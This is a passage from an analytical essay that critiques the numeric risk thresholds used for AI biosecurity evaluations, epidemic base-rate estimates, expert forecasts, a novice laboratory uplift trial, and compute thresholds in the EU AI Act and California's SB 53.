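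Anthropic's own model may be more elaborate, but it still requires judgments about how large the risk already is and how much risk is too much. To use invented figures, the threshold is 2.8 if *B* is 1,000 expected deaths a year and *T* is 2,800, but also if *B* is 10 and *T* is 28, or if *B* is 100,000 and *T* is 280,000. Readers might accept one of those pairs and be appalled by another, but they can't tell from the ratio which pair was used.

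Changing either judgment by a factor of two moves the thresholds a long way:

| Change | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | 5 |
| Twice the tolerable risk, or half the baseline | 5.6 | 10 |
| Half the tolerable risk, or twice the baseline | 1.4 | 2.5 |

Opus 4 would have exceeded both thresholds in the bottom row, and Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released with the weaker safeguards, would have exceeded the lower one. Neither model would have come close to either threshold in the middle row.

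A factor of two is a modest error for the baseline, because large biological attacks are so rare that past cases are weak evidence of their frequency. A much smaller error would have been enough to change the reading of this trial. If the true baseline was 11% higher than the company assumed, the lower threshold falls to 2.53, which is what Opus 4 scored. Anthropic wrote in a footnote to *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that its own staff debate how large the risk is, and even whether they can estimate it meaningfully. That uncertainty seems too great to support a threshold with two significant figures.

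Anthropic described the upper threshold in terms of "additional" risk, so perhaps it limits the increase over the baseline rather than the total risk. If *A* is the largest acceptable increase, the threshold becomes 1 + *A*/*B*. Halving *A* then lowers the threshold from 2.8 to 1.9, instead of the 1.4 that halving a limit on total risk would give.

The simple version also assumes that every attacker uses the model and that the model creates no new attackers. If only half of them use it, the uplift must be 4.6 for the total risk to reach 2.8 times the baseline. If everyone uses it and easier planning also draws in 50% more attackers, an uplift of 1.9 is enough. These are structural assumptions, and the card doesn't show which ones Anthropic made.

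### How precisely did the trial measure uplift?

The gap between 2.53 and 2.8 is small, and so were the groups. The card doesn't explain what "±" means in the scores, so it's unclear how far off the measured ratio could be by chance. The "±" could be the standard deviation, which describes how much individual participants differed, a 95% confidence interval for the average, or the standard error, which is about half as wide as that interval.

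The next table gives 95% intervals for the uplift under each reading. We assume nine people in each group and use Fieller's method, a standard way to get an interval for the ratio of two averages.

| Meaning of "±" | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1.8 to 4.1 | 1.2 to 2.7 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.6 to 5.4 | 1.0 to 3.6 |
| Standard error | 1.0 upward, no upper limit | 0.6 upward, no upper limit |

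Most of the uncertainty in the ratio comes from the control group. Its average is low, so an error of a few points changes the ratio a lot. In the bottom row, the control group's average is so uncertain that it could be zero, which is why the interval has no upper limit.

Opus 4's interval includes 2.8 on every reading and 5 on two of them. Anthropic was therefore right not to treat 2.53 as safely below 2.8. Even on the most favorable reading, Anthropic would have needed roughly 120 people in each group for an interval around 2.53 to exclude 2.8.

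Anthropic took the trial to suggest that Sonnet 4 "does not meet the ASL-3 bar". That follows only if "±" means the standard deviation, and even then the interval ends at 2.7, just below the threshold. Anthropic had other evidence about Sonnet 4, but on the two wider readings of "±", this trial could not rule out the danger for either model.

These intervals account only for chance differences in who took part, not for the rubric, which also affects the ratio. *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*, a forum summary of the company's earlier results, put that older model's uplift on the bioweapons evaluations at about 2.1. By May, Deloitte had updated its rubric, and Anthropic reported 1.53 for the same model. If both figures come from the same trial, as seems likely, the new rubric cut the measured uplift by more than a quarter. The old rubric might not have raised Opus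 4's ratio in the same proportion, but if it had, the ratio would have been about 3.5, well above the lower threshold of 2.8. That threshold means little without its rubric, and whoever changes one ought to reconsider the other.

### From a plan to an attack

*T* and *B* measure real harm, but the trial measured the quality of written plans, so comparing 2.53 with *T*/*B* assumes that a plan with 2.53 times the score is 2.53 times as likely to work. Anthropic acknowledged that written plans are much weaker evidence than real attempts, because they leave out access to materials, persistence and *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill people gain from laboratory work. It used a similar threshold anyway, to be conservative.

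The same scores are consistent with very different real uplifts. Suppose an attack takes five independent steps, and a group's average score is its chance of completing each step. The control group would then succeed 0.1% of the time and the Opus 4 group 10% of the time, which is about a 100-fold uplift. Suppose instead that one critical failure stops an attack. Everyone in the trial had at least one, so everyone would have failed and the model would have made no difference. Neither assumption is realistic, but the scores alone don't rule out either one.

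Skeptics usually object that amateurs would fail in the laboratory however good their plans were. This objection affects the threshold more than the measured ratio. If 99 in 100 amateurs would fail at the laboratory work with or without AI, that failure rate divides both groups' chances by 100 and leaves their ratio unchanged. But it also lowers the baseline, so the company could tolerate more uplift. A skeptic therefore needs to know whether Anthropic's baseline already includes those failures, which isn't clear from the card.

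Ho and Berg pointed out that even trials with real laboratory work could overstate uplift by supplying equipment that an attacker would struggle to get, or understate it by giving people too little time. Anthropic's laboratory pilot in 2024 found no uplift, but it had eight participants and fairly basic tasks.

### The decision

Anthropic's rule, applied literally, would have cleared Opus 4, since its uplift of 2.53 was below the threshold of 2.8. The company instead said the result was close enough that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3.

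Its other tests also gave mixed results. In two of them, the AI worked through long virology tasks by itself. A score below 50% would rule out the danger and a score above 80% would indicate it. Opus 4 scored 83% and 72% with several attempts allowed, and Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 64%. Deloitte's biosecurity staff questioned both models and thought Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process. However, Opus 4 beat the experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than the older Sonnet 3.7 and short of the threshold of 27.

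On a test of virology knowledge, the threshold was the average expert's score of 22%. Sonnet 3.7 had already passed that, and Anthropic had released it with ASL-2 safeguards. None of these thresholds was an automatic trigger. The chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, weighed the evidence as a whole.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 and Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. The company could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the capability threshold, but had not concluded that the model had done so, and it called the decision precautionary and provisional. In *Activating ASL3 protections*, Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

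*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic had started preparing these safeguards before it had a model that required them, which also made caution easier. A company with no safeguards ready would have had a strong reason to argue that they weren't needed because 2.53 is below the threshold of 2.8.

Ho and Berg thought the decision largely justified. They thought existing tests made it plausible that chatbots can enable amateurs to make biological weapons, and that this was enough to justify a precaution even though the evidence was not strong. They worried that outsiders had to take the results on trust, even though a company that tests its own models has a reason to test them lightly or underreport what it finds.

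Anthropic attracted this scrutiny partly because it published numbers. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compared seven AI companies and listed such a trial only for Anthropic. Ho and Berg found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had given no clear risk thresholds for individual biological tests.

The same difficulty arose with a second, higher weapons threshold, which Anthropic had added in March 2025 for models that could substantially help a state program with moderate resources. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 that November, it again judged that the model was below this threshold. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, agreed with the conclusion but thought the published case for it was weak. The case seemed to rest mostly on another trial with written plans, in which the model had come extremely close to the limit.

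Greenblatt's own confidence came largely from outside the system card, including from the assumption that Opus 4.5 was not a big jump from earlier models. He would have been much less sure based on the system card alone. He wanted outsiders to review the biological tests, but he also thought it would be fairly reasonable for Anthropic to admit that good testing was too hard and that it was making its best guess.

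### Thresholds in words

Anthropic moved some way in that direction in February 2026, with version 3.0 of its policy. The policy's formal thresholds had always been in words, and the company had tried to apply them to a particular test using numbers such as 2.8 and 5. Under the new version, Anthropic puts less emphasis on whether a test rules a danger in or out, and instead gives an overall judgment of the risk, partly in regular risk reports.

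The policy now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers known weapons and keeps roughly the old ASL-3 wording, which concerns significant help for people with basic training. CB-2 covers new weapons. In April 2026 its definition was significantly helping capable groups, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, cause far more damage than Covid-19 did.

The first system card under the new policy, for Claude Mythos Preview, made the problem with "significant" clear. Anthropic conceded that, read very literally, the CB-2 definition already covered this model and many others, because they make such teams more productive in general. It said it had meant a much larger effect, comparable to constant access to a world-leading expert, and that it would probably revise the text.

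In June, in the card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic redefined CB-2 as the ability to replace the expertise whose scarcity now limits the development of new weapons. A model crosses the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to do what would otherwise require recruiting one of the world's few leading specialists. This is an improvement because testers can compare specialists with generalists who have the model.

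These cards still use numbers as "benchmarks of notable capability". For Mythos Preview, more than a dozen experts rated the model's help from 0 to 4. Anthropic treated a median of 2 as a meaningful sign of CB-1 ability, and a 4 from at least a third of the experts as a sign of plausible CB-2 ability. The median was 2 and nobody gave a 4. The card doesn't explain why the cutoff was a third instead of a quarter or a half.

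Missing a benchmark does not necessarily change Anthropic's conclusion about a model. The old 80% threshold for the virology tasks became one such benchmark, and Mythos 5 scored 77% on one of those tasks, below both the benchmark and its predecessor's 81%. Anthropic attributed this to shorter answers that skipped steps the rubric rewards, and still treated the model as having CB-1 ability. That was sensible given how strong the model was elsewhere, but it means the 80% benchmark has little effect on the conclusion.

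The strongest sign that Mythos 5 might be near CB-2 came from a defensive exercise on plant disease. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to design a strategy for protecting a crop. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were generalists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

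This looks like the substitution that the new definition describes, but there were only six teams. If the ranking had been random, generalists would have had a one in five chance of taking the top two places.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was close to the CB-2 threshold but still below it, mainly because the model was weak at producing new ideas and judging which plans would work. Anthropic said this judgment was much less clear than it had been for earlier models. It then acted much as it had in 2025, and added new restrictions on advanced biology to Claude Fable 5, the version of the model for general use.

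Later judgments rely on this one. In July, Anthropic ran no trials with people for Claude Opus 5 because it considered the model no more capable than Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), part of the evidence for that ranking was a protein-design project that Mythos 5 completed once and an early version of Opus 5 twice failed to complete. In September, Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 as well, "with some uncertainty".

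*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, agreed with that conclusion. Its main criticism was that too much depended on the subjective ratings of a few people, possibly fewer than ten, with only three assessing the model's help with chemical weapons. It also found no sign that Anthropic had asked anyone outside the company to check the judgment before release, although Anthropic had done so for other risks.

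Describing a threshold in words, such as "functionally substitute", avoids the false precision of 2.8, which Anthropic hadn't followed strictly anyway, but it makes the judgment harder to challenge because nobody can check the words with arithmetic. With the numbers, Ho and Berg could multiply 25% by 5 and show that something was wrong, and anyone can work out that an 11% error in the baseline would have put Opus 4 exactly at the threshold.

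### Warning levels below the threshold

In both 2025 and 2026, Anthropic strengthened its safeguards without finding that a model had crossed the relevant threshold. One proposal, made after the release of Mythos 5, would add intermediate warning levels to plan for such cases.

The argument starts from an imbalance in the evidence needed to decide whether a model has crossed CB-2. No company can ethically test whether its model enables someone to build a new biological weapon, so every test covers only part of the process. A company needs evidence about nearly every step to conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, but one step where the model falls short is enough to conclude that it hasn't. Honest evaluators will therefore tend to answer "not crossed", and any extra safeguards are then up to the company.

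Under the proposal, CB-1 and CB-2 would remain as red lines. Below them, companies would commit in advance to triggers they can measure, each tied to one bottleneck. A trigger might be based on how long people with access to the model take to finish a task in a trial, or how much an expert has to correct the model's work. A company that reached a trigger would have to strengthen its safeguards or justify not doing so.

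The triggers would also be judgment parameters, and the proposal doesn't suggest values for them. Suppose a company had promised to act once teams could do 60 days' work in two days. The graders' average for the plant-disease exercise was 72.5 days, so Mythos 5 would have set off that trigger, but not one set at 90 days. Someone would have to choose the threshold, and the 72.5 is itself an average of expert guesses. But the company would have to choose before it saw the result, and outsiders could dispute the number while doing so might still change what the company did.

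## Base rates and expert forecasts of AI-assisted epidemics

To set its uplift thresholds, Anthropic needed an estimate of the harm that biological attacks would do without AI, but it did not publish one. Other researchers have published estimates. No terrorist has ever caused an epidemic, so they had no past cases from which to estimate how often this would happen, and they also had to judge how much AI would raise that rate.

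### The rate of an event that has never happened

Murray and colleagues call biological weapons an exception to the shortage of data on AI risk, because years without an attack put an upper limit on how frequent attacks can be. If an event has the same chance *p* every year, independently of other years, the chance of *n* quiet years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

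(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

For 50 quiet years, the bound is 6% a year.

To get a best guess rather than an upper bound, Bayesian statisticians start with a *prior*, which describes how plausible each rate is before they look at the data. One prior they often use when they know little gives an estimate of (*k* + 0.5)/*n* for *k* events in *n* years. With no events, this is 0.5/*n*, or 1% a year for 50 years. Another common prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible, gives 1/*n*, or 2%, so the 0.5 is a judgment parameter.

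The estimate also depends on which past events count. Some researchers suspect that an accident in scientific work caused the 1977 influenza pandemic, and scientists still dispute the origin of Covid-19. For the 50 years from 1977 to 2026, the choices give:

| Events counted | Number | Estimate per year | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate epidemics only | 0 | 1% | 6% |
| Also 1977, as an accident | 1 | 3% | 9.5% |
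| Also Covid-19, as an accident | 2 | 5% | 12.6% |

Starting the count in 1978 would bring the second row back to about 1%.

Counting all biological attacks gives more cases, but they provide little evidence about how often an attack would cause an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Terrorist attacks with biological agents killed nine people in total between 1970 and 2019, according to *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the nonprofit research group GovAI.

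Counting attempts doesn't improve the estimate unless we know from other evidence how likely an attempt is to succeed. Righetti counts 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024, about 0.4 a year. None caused an epidemic, so the same Bayesian rule puts the chance that an attempt causes one at roughly 0.5/13. Multiplying the yearly rate of attempts by that chance gives (13/32) × (0.5/13) = 0.5/32, or 1.6% a year. The number of attempts cancels, so 130 attempts without an epidemic would give the same answer. If experts put the chance of success at one in a thousand, the estimate falls to 0.04% a year, but it then depends mostly on their judgment.

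All these formulas assume that next year will resemble the past, and nearly all the quiet years came before capable AI.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's study

Experts can use knowledge that a count of years without an epidemic leaves out, such as how hard the laboratory work is. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the study and recruited the experts from leading molecular biology laboratories, an engineering-biology consortium, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tanks. Twenty-seven of the 46 had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

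The researchers asked for the probability that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. They then asked for the same probability under 13 assumptions about what AI would be able to do by early 2026, and again under assumptions about safeguards.

| Assumption | Median expert's forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
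| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

One safeguard would have AI companies keep their models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. The other would legally require synthetic DNA companies to screen customers and orders.

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, experts estimated that safeguards would lower the risk from 1.25% to 0.4% in a scenario where an AI helps people in the laboratory. The abstract gives 0.3%, 1.5% and 0.4% in that order, so a reader could easily think that safeguards lower the 1.5% to 0.4%, but the 1.5% is the estimate for an AI that does well on a test.

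The median respondent expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The researchers then gave the test to teams of virologists and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the best of five teams by April 2025. AI had probably also met another of the 13 conditions, which was giving strong answers to long written questions about biological threats.

Someone who imagines AI reaching a result on one test five years early probably imagines other advances too, including more practical help for novices. The actual result came without evidence of those advances, so it doesn't follow that the experts' forecast should now be 1.5%.

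A later survey by the institute supports this reading. Months after o3 had matched the best team, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The respondents' median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though the question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. They were different people from those in the earlier survey, so the comparison is only suggestive.

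That 0.3% covers epidemics caused by accidents as well as attacks. Under the 0.5/*n* rule, it corresponds to 167 years without such an epidemic, and anyone who attributes the 1977 pandemic to an accident would start from a base rate ten times as high. The forecasters may have good reasons for a lower estimate, but a count of past events doesn't support one.

The medians also don't show how widely the forecasters disagreed. In the later survey, a quarter of them gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. If the top quarter averaged 5%, the mean forecast would be at least 1.3%, more than four times the median. In the 2025 study, according to Righetti, respondents' estimates of how many people could succeed in a laboratory spanned several orders of magnitude, and respondents split into two groups over whether a virus that could cause an epidemic is already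 known.

### Righetti's conversion from a trial result to a risk

Righetti modeled what a laboratory trial would imply for the risk of an epidemic. His model covers epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people and are caused by attackers acting alone or in groups of up to five. It multiplies six factors separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering, and everyone else.

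| Factor | Doctorates | Graduates | Others | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million | US data, extended to the world and adjusted |
| Could make a known virus in a laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.1% | Judged from surveys and analogies |
| Would also succeed outside one | 67% | 33% | 33% | Judged from past plots |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 | Judged from other kinds of violence |
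| A release causes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% | Judged, partly from private conversations |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | Natural pandemics |

The fourth factor shows how much the choice of past cases matters. For graduates, past pursuit of biological agents suggests about 0.01 attempts per million people a year, while plots against US presidents suggest about 0.1. Righetti chose 0.03, roughly the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. The WASH-1400 team placed its control-rod estimate the same way. The institute's respondents gave answers from 0.01 to 100, but Righetti gave these answers less weight because some seemed unreasonably high to him.

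For graduates, the third factor is 50% in his text, 26% in one table and 33% in the summary table above. Using 50% instead of 26% for graduates and others raises the product of his central values only from 0.16% to 0.20% a year, but in the AI scenario below it raises the product from 1.1% to 2.0%.

Using a simulation, Righetti estimates the yearly risk without further AI progress at 0.15%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%. He estimates that the risk would rise to 1.05% if a randomized trial found that AI increased the share of graduates who can make an influenza virus by ten percentage points and a panel rated AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory.

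The trial would directly support only one of the changes he makes. We can add the changes one at a time to the product of his central values, which comes out close to his simulated results:

| Change, added to those above it | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.17% |
| Graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.57% |
| Doctorates' success rises from 20% to 40% | 0.69% |
| Others' success rises from 0.1% to 1% | 0.81% |
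| Graduates and others become twice as likely to try | 1.38% |

About two thirds of the increase comes from the last three rows. Righetti explains two of them in a footnote, where he says that an AI that helps novices this much would probably help experts too, and that people who expect to succeed are more likely to try. Both reasons are sensible, but neither is a reason to choose a doubling over, say, a 30% rise. The tenfold increase for others appears in his table but not in that footnote.

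Even the second row contains a judgment, because Righetti applies all ten points to the attackers. He estimates elsewhere that only 32% of would-be attackers who put in one month of effort would continue for three months, the length of his imagined trial. If AI helped only those people, graduates' success rate would rise to about 4%, and the risk in that row would be 0.30%.

He reports expected deaths of 2,000 a year without further AI progress and 14,000 in the AI scenario, but these are medians of his simulations. Expected deaths should be a mean, and the median understates it here, just as Bates's median understated the risk of AI catastrophe. If we assume lognormal distributions that match his ranges, the means are about four times as high, roughly 8,000 and 58,000.

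Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model, and he advised them to spend about five hours on it. Their medians were 0.1% without further AI progress and 0.6% in the AI scenario, fairly close to his. Their agreement is weak confirmation because they had read his draft, including his reasoning. For some factors, two reviewers' 90% ranges did not overlap.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

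When Righetti wrote his report, he knew of no public study of how well non-experts do in a laboratory. He then helped run one, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models. The models included Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had tested in its planning trial. They ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

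The participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together model the making of a virus. The organizers provided a laboratory, materials and safety training, but no instructions for the tasks. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group each one came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells, which had the highest success rate of the three tasks. In that group 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, though the difference could be due to chance. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures, and for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step with AI than without it.

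Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the results. It estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.6. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.3, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35.

The trial was too small to rule out a large relative effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. With the rates they found, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

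The study was more informative about absolute differences. By our calculation, the 95% interval for the effect on the core tasks runs from about ten percentage points worse with AI to seven points better. This interval excludes a ten-point improvement, so the mid-2025 models probably did not meet Righetti's laboratory condition. Multiplying graduates' success in his model by 1.3 raises the yearly risk by only 7%, while multiplying it by 2.35, the top of the range, raises the risk by 31%.

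The trial's results can replace part of one judgment, the effect of AI on novices' laboratory success. They also provide a measured baseline success rate of 6.6%, but this is not directly comparable with Righetti's 1% because the trial's tasks were separate and partly simplified, and participants had only eight weeks.

The other factors remain judgments. The organizers supplied the materials, so the trial didn't test whether people could get them without attracting attention. It also can't be used to estimate how many people want to cause an epidemic or whether a release would spread. The organizers paid the participants, 84% of whom attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, so the trial doesn't measure how long an attacker would persist. It also excluded people with substantial laboratory experience, although people with doctorates account for about 70% of the risk in Righetti's model before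 any AI uplift.

Hong and colleagues found few other public trials with hands-on laboratory work, and these were short or had at most ten participants. In one, Romero-Severson and colleagues had ten novices try a basic genetic-engineering task. Those with AI did somewhat better, but with so few people the difference could easily be luck. A trial that small can't replace any number in a risk model, though it can help researchers design a larger trial.

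Righetti, writing for METR (2026), warned that even the large trial might understate what AI can do outside it. Other developers may build tools around the models, and people may need months to learn to use AI well. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the AI to examine. But people who used AI more, or uploaded more images, were not clearly more successful at growing cells.

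The age of the trial's models is a bigger limitation. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and all the models it used predate Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic judged to be close to its higher weapons threshold. Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year. This one cost $1.9 million, and he considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money.

### What the trial did to the forecasts

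Before seeing the trial's results, the 77 forecasters in the later survey predicted a median success rate of 12% without AI and 27% with it. Superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, but the groups were so small that these differences may be noise. This panel overestimated how much AI would help in the laboratory, although the earlier panel had underestimated how soon AI would do well on a virology test.

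Parry and colleagues then showed the forecasters the trial results and asked again about the risk of an outbreak in 2028. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecast from the 15 people who had predicted the trial best fell from 0.18% to 0.10%, so weighting forecasters by performance, as Cooke proposed, would probably have lowered the estimate further. But skill at predicting a laboratory trial may not carry over to predicting epidemics.

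The forecasters also estimated the risk if a future trial had a stronger result. If 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate would be 0.7% instead of 0.3%. A fivefold uplift would therefore only slightly more than double their estimate, whereas in the simple formula for Anthropic's threshold, risk rises in proportion to uplift.

Righetti's conversion is much steeper than the forecasters'. In his scenario, a rise of ten percentage points, half the rise they considered, multiplies the risk by seven. Part of the gap arises because his question covers only lone attackers, while theirs includes accidents and every kind of attacker, many of whom would gain little from help for novices. The rest depends largely on whether better tools would also lead more people to attempt an attack, which a laboratory trial cannot measure.

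## Compute and damage thresholds in AI law

Legislators can't test every new model, so AI laws mostly rely on *training compute*, which developers can calculate in advance. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as a single multiplication. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that an Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At that rate, about 53,000 of these chips would reach the EU's main threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in a week.

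| Number | Where it appears | What it does | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | US executive order, 2023 | Required reports to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| 10²⁶ operations | California's SB 53 | Defines a "frontier" model | Took effect in January 2026 |
| 10²⁵ operations | EU AI Act | Creates a presumption of "systemic risk" | Enforceable since August 2026 |
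| 10²³ operations | EU guidelines | Indicates a general-purpose model | Published in July 2025 |
| One third of the original compute | EU guidelines | Makes whoever modifies a model its legal provider | Published in July 2025 |
| 50 people or $1 billion | California's SB 53 | Defines a "catastrophic risk" | Took effect in January 2026 |

### Why 10²⁶ and 10²⁵?

The executive order required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share how they protected those models and what safety tests had found. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which used the same number, and the state then passed a milder bill, SB 53. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), SB 53 requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Brookings' *What is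 California's AI safety law?* estimates that the law covers five to eight companies.

KSL's 2024 news report *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* says that people who wrote the 10²⁶ rules called the number an imperfect starting point for separating the best systems of the time from a more powerful next generation. That is a reason to set the threshold somewhat above existing models, but not a reason to choose 10²⁶ over, say, 3 × 10²⁵. The report also misstates the threshold as 10²⁶ calculations *each second*. The rules count total calculations, so for a 100-day training run the error is a factor of 8.6 million.

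Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) write in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, that EU legislators "likely" chose 10²⁵ to capture the most advanced models at the time of drafting. These outside experts advising the Commission apparently had to infer the purpose, so other readers can hardly be expected to know it. The Act's recital 111, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls for an "initial threshold" that regulators adjust as algorithms and hardware improve.

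*What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024) equates the two thresholds with training runs costing roughly $10 million and $100 million. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected. His prediction looks right so far. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably cross the EU's threshold within months.

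Raising the threshold to 10²⁶, as Erben and colleagues recommend, would help only temporarily. Heim and Koessler put the growth of training compute at about fourfold a year, and at that rate the compute used to train the largest models grows tenfold in about 20 months.

The Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold without a new law. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies, and that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities. By April the Commission had not committed to a change, and 10²⁵ appears to still apply in December.

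The number now has legal consequences. Since August 2, the European Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office sent companies the first formal requests for information three weeks later.

### Two numbers from the EU guidelines

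The clearest published derivation of a compute threshold is for a lesser-known one, 10²³ training operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than that to train and can generate language, images or video. The AI Act's recitals suggest that a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) should count as general-purpose, so the Commission estimated the training compute of eight unnamed models of about that size.

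The results run from 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³, with a median of about 1.6 × 10²³. Rounding that to 10²³ is reasonable. But the Commission had proposed 10²² in its draft, when the examples included several smaller research models. It then removed those models because universities and nonprofits had trained them, and it considered them unrepresentative of what the law should cover. As with the base rate of epidemics, the choice of which cases to count changed the result, here by a factor of ten. The Commission did explain this choice in a footnote.

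The guidelines explain the one-third rule in much less detail. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes its legal provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The European Commission explains that the limit should be relative because the same change takes more compute on a larger model. It justifies the fraction itself only by an "expectation" that this much training will change a model significantly. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the threshold is meant to be high enough that most fine-tuning stays below it.

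Some evidence suggests that much smaller modifications can matter. Erben and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on the later training that improved its reasoning, which equals 25% of the compute used before that stage. A different company doing the same training on DeepSeek's base model would have stayed under the limit. Heim and Koessler found that fine-tuning usually took about 1% of the initial compute, while improvements after initial training could help as much as increasing the initial compute 5- to 20-fold.

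In another study for the Commission's research centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues say that such thresholds are hard to set and recommend experiments to check how well these measures predict changes in behavior. The Commission says that few modifications currently meet the criterion and that it may revise its approach.

If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original compute of a systemic-risk model, the limit becomes a third of 10²⁵ operations. For a model that actually took 5 × 10²⁵ operations, that is about 7% of the original compute instead of 33%.

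### Estimating a model's training compute

For many language models, the guidelines give a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

*C* is the training compute, *P* the number of parameters and *D* the number of *tokens*, the words and word fragments the model trains on. The 6 is the approximate number of operations each parameter takes part in for each token, about two when the model makes its prediction and about four when the computer works out how to correct it. The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token.

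One of the Commission's eight examples has 3.8 billion parameters and trained on 3.3 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²²

That is slightly below the line for a general-purpose model and about 130 times below the line for systemic risk.

The other method multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieve in practice. The Commission used it for an image model trained for 200,000 chip-hours. It assumed the chips achieved 50% of their top speed and got about 10²³ operations. At 40%, the result would be 8.6 × 10²², below the threshold. The 50% is a judgment parameter, though the Commission states it.

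The formula is easy to apply, but someone also has to decide which operations count. Initial training of a hypothetical model with 250 billion parameters on 6 trillion tokens takes 9.0 × 10²⁴ operations, 10% below the systemic-risk threshold. The next table applies the Commission's counting rules to different ways of developing this model.

| How the company develops the model | What counts | Total |
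|---|---|---|
| Initial training only | All of it | 9.0 × 10²⁴ |
| A same-sized model writes 10 trillion tokens, and the company privately uses the best trillion as part of the 6 trillion | Writing all 10 trillion | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
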